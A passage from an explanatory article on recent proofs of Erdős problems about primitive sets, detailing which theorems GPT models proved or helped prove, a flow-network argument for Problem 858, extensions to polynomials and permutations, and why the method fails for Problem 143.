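In 1935, Felix Behrend proved the case where the range starts at 1, and mathematicians later found the best constant for that case, 1/√(2π). Alexeev and colleagues could not recover this constant, because their method gives the right order of magnitude but loses a constant factor.

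### Which parts came from AI

Alexeev and colleagues describe how AI contributed to five of the six theorems:

| Theorem | Before April 2026 | AI's part in the initial proof |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | open | autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Problem 1217 | open | similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Problem 164 | proved by Lichtman | assistance from GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Banks–Martin for odd primes | open | assistance from an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro |
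| 2 is Erdős-strong | open | help from GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Ahlswede–Khachatrian–Sárközy inequality | proved in 2004 | none mentioned |

The entry for Problem 164 is the most informative because the authors also list the main human contributions, which are the ideas that make the proof work: the downward chain, the bound from the eta function, and the suggestion of the inequality with the slack. For Problem 1217, by contrast, the model found an initial proof by itself, as it had for Problem 1196.

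The word "assistance" is vague for the other two proofs. According to the announcement, people sometimes suggested key inequalities, which AI tools then quickly tested numerically or even proved, and there were also pen-and-paper calculations. But the paper links only to the conversation for Problem 1196, so readers can't tell from it who supplied which step of the other proofs.

The authors also used ChatGPT to write code for figures, search the literature, proofread and suggest additional results. Five of the paper's remarks grew out of ChatGPT's suggestions, and the authors discarded several others. One remark extends the bound for Problem 1196 to sets in which a divisibility chain can have up to h members. The extension is useful but easy. Such a set splits into at most h primitive sets, so its Erdős sum is at most about h.

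Whatever the models supplied, the authors state that they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves.

### Problem 858 and other settings

People were using the method elsewhere before the paper came out. Problem 858 relaxes the definition of a primitive set. A set may contain both a and a multiple at, unless every prime factor of t is larger than a. For example, it may contain both 3 and 6, but not both 3 and 15. The problem asks how large the sum of 1/n over such a set of numbers up to N can be, divided by log N.

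This share tends to 0 for primitive sets but not here, because all the integers from √N to N form an allowed set with a share of about 1/2. If a and its multiple a·t both lie in that range, then t is at most √N, so it cannot have a prime factor larger than a.

In *Erdős Problem #858*, Bloom credits Przemek Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro with showing that the best possible share tends to about 0.619. (The May paper misstates the condition on t, with N in place of a.) A forum member summarised the proof as a flow network in which each number n sends an amount 1/n to a single smaller number. Numbers above roughly N^0.28 send more than they receive, and numbers below that receive more than they send. For an allowed set, the sum of 1/n equals the total surplus of all the numbers whose flow reaches the set. The sum is therefore largest when the set collects the flow from every number above that threshold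 and none below it, so the best set consists of the numbers above the threshold that send their flow directly to a number below it. This argument doesn't use the von Mangoldt function, so only the general idea carried over from Problem 1196.

Chojecki could not get the result from one prompt. He called his first note "a messy result of back-and-forth" with several instances of the model. Another forum member ran AI checks on that note and a shorter version, and told him he was rushing. The checks reported minor issues in both versions. Aristotle later translated the shorter argument into Lean but left two statements unproved, one of them Mertens' theorem. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Problem 1196, although the flow summary shows that at least one other person had followed the argument.

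Sawin extended the method from whole numbers to polynomials over a finite field, which factor into irreducible polynomials much as whole numbers factor into primes. Gorodetsky extended it to permutations, which break up into cycles. One permutation lies below another if deleting cycles from the second and relabelling what is left gives the first. Each step of the natural counterpart to the von Mangoldt chain deletes the cycle containing one of the permuted objects, chosen at random. A cycle of length 3 among 10 objects disappears with probability 3/10, just as a prime factor p of n disappears with a probability proportional to log p.

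Tao hopes for something broader, a "developmental anatomy of integers" that would treat a large number as gaining or losing prime factors over time. So far this is mostly a suggestion, though the zeta process has already reproduced several classical theorems.

### Where the method stops

All of these applications need an order in which the chains can move, which Problem 143 does not seem to have. The problem concerns a set of real numbers, all at least 2, in which no whole-number multiple of one member comes within 1 of another. Erdős asked whether the sum of 1/(x log x) over such a set must still be finite.

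The relation "has a multiple within 1 of" cannot simply replace "divides", because it does not carry over from one step to the next. Twice 10 is within 1 of 20.9, and three times 20.9 is 62.7, but no multiple of 10 is within 1 of 62.7. The problem therefore allows the set {10, 62.7}, yet a chain from 62.7 to 20.9 to 10 would meet it twice. This breaks the principle that a chain meets the set at most once, and Alexeev and colleagues found no other order to use instead.

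The best result they cite on this problem uses different tools, *GCD graphs*, which record large common factors between numbers. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, Youness Lamzouri and Lichtman used them to prove that the sum of 1/x over the set's members up to N grows more slowly than log N. The set is therefore sparse on average, but the sum Erdős asked about could still be infinite.
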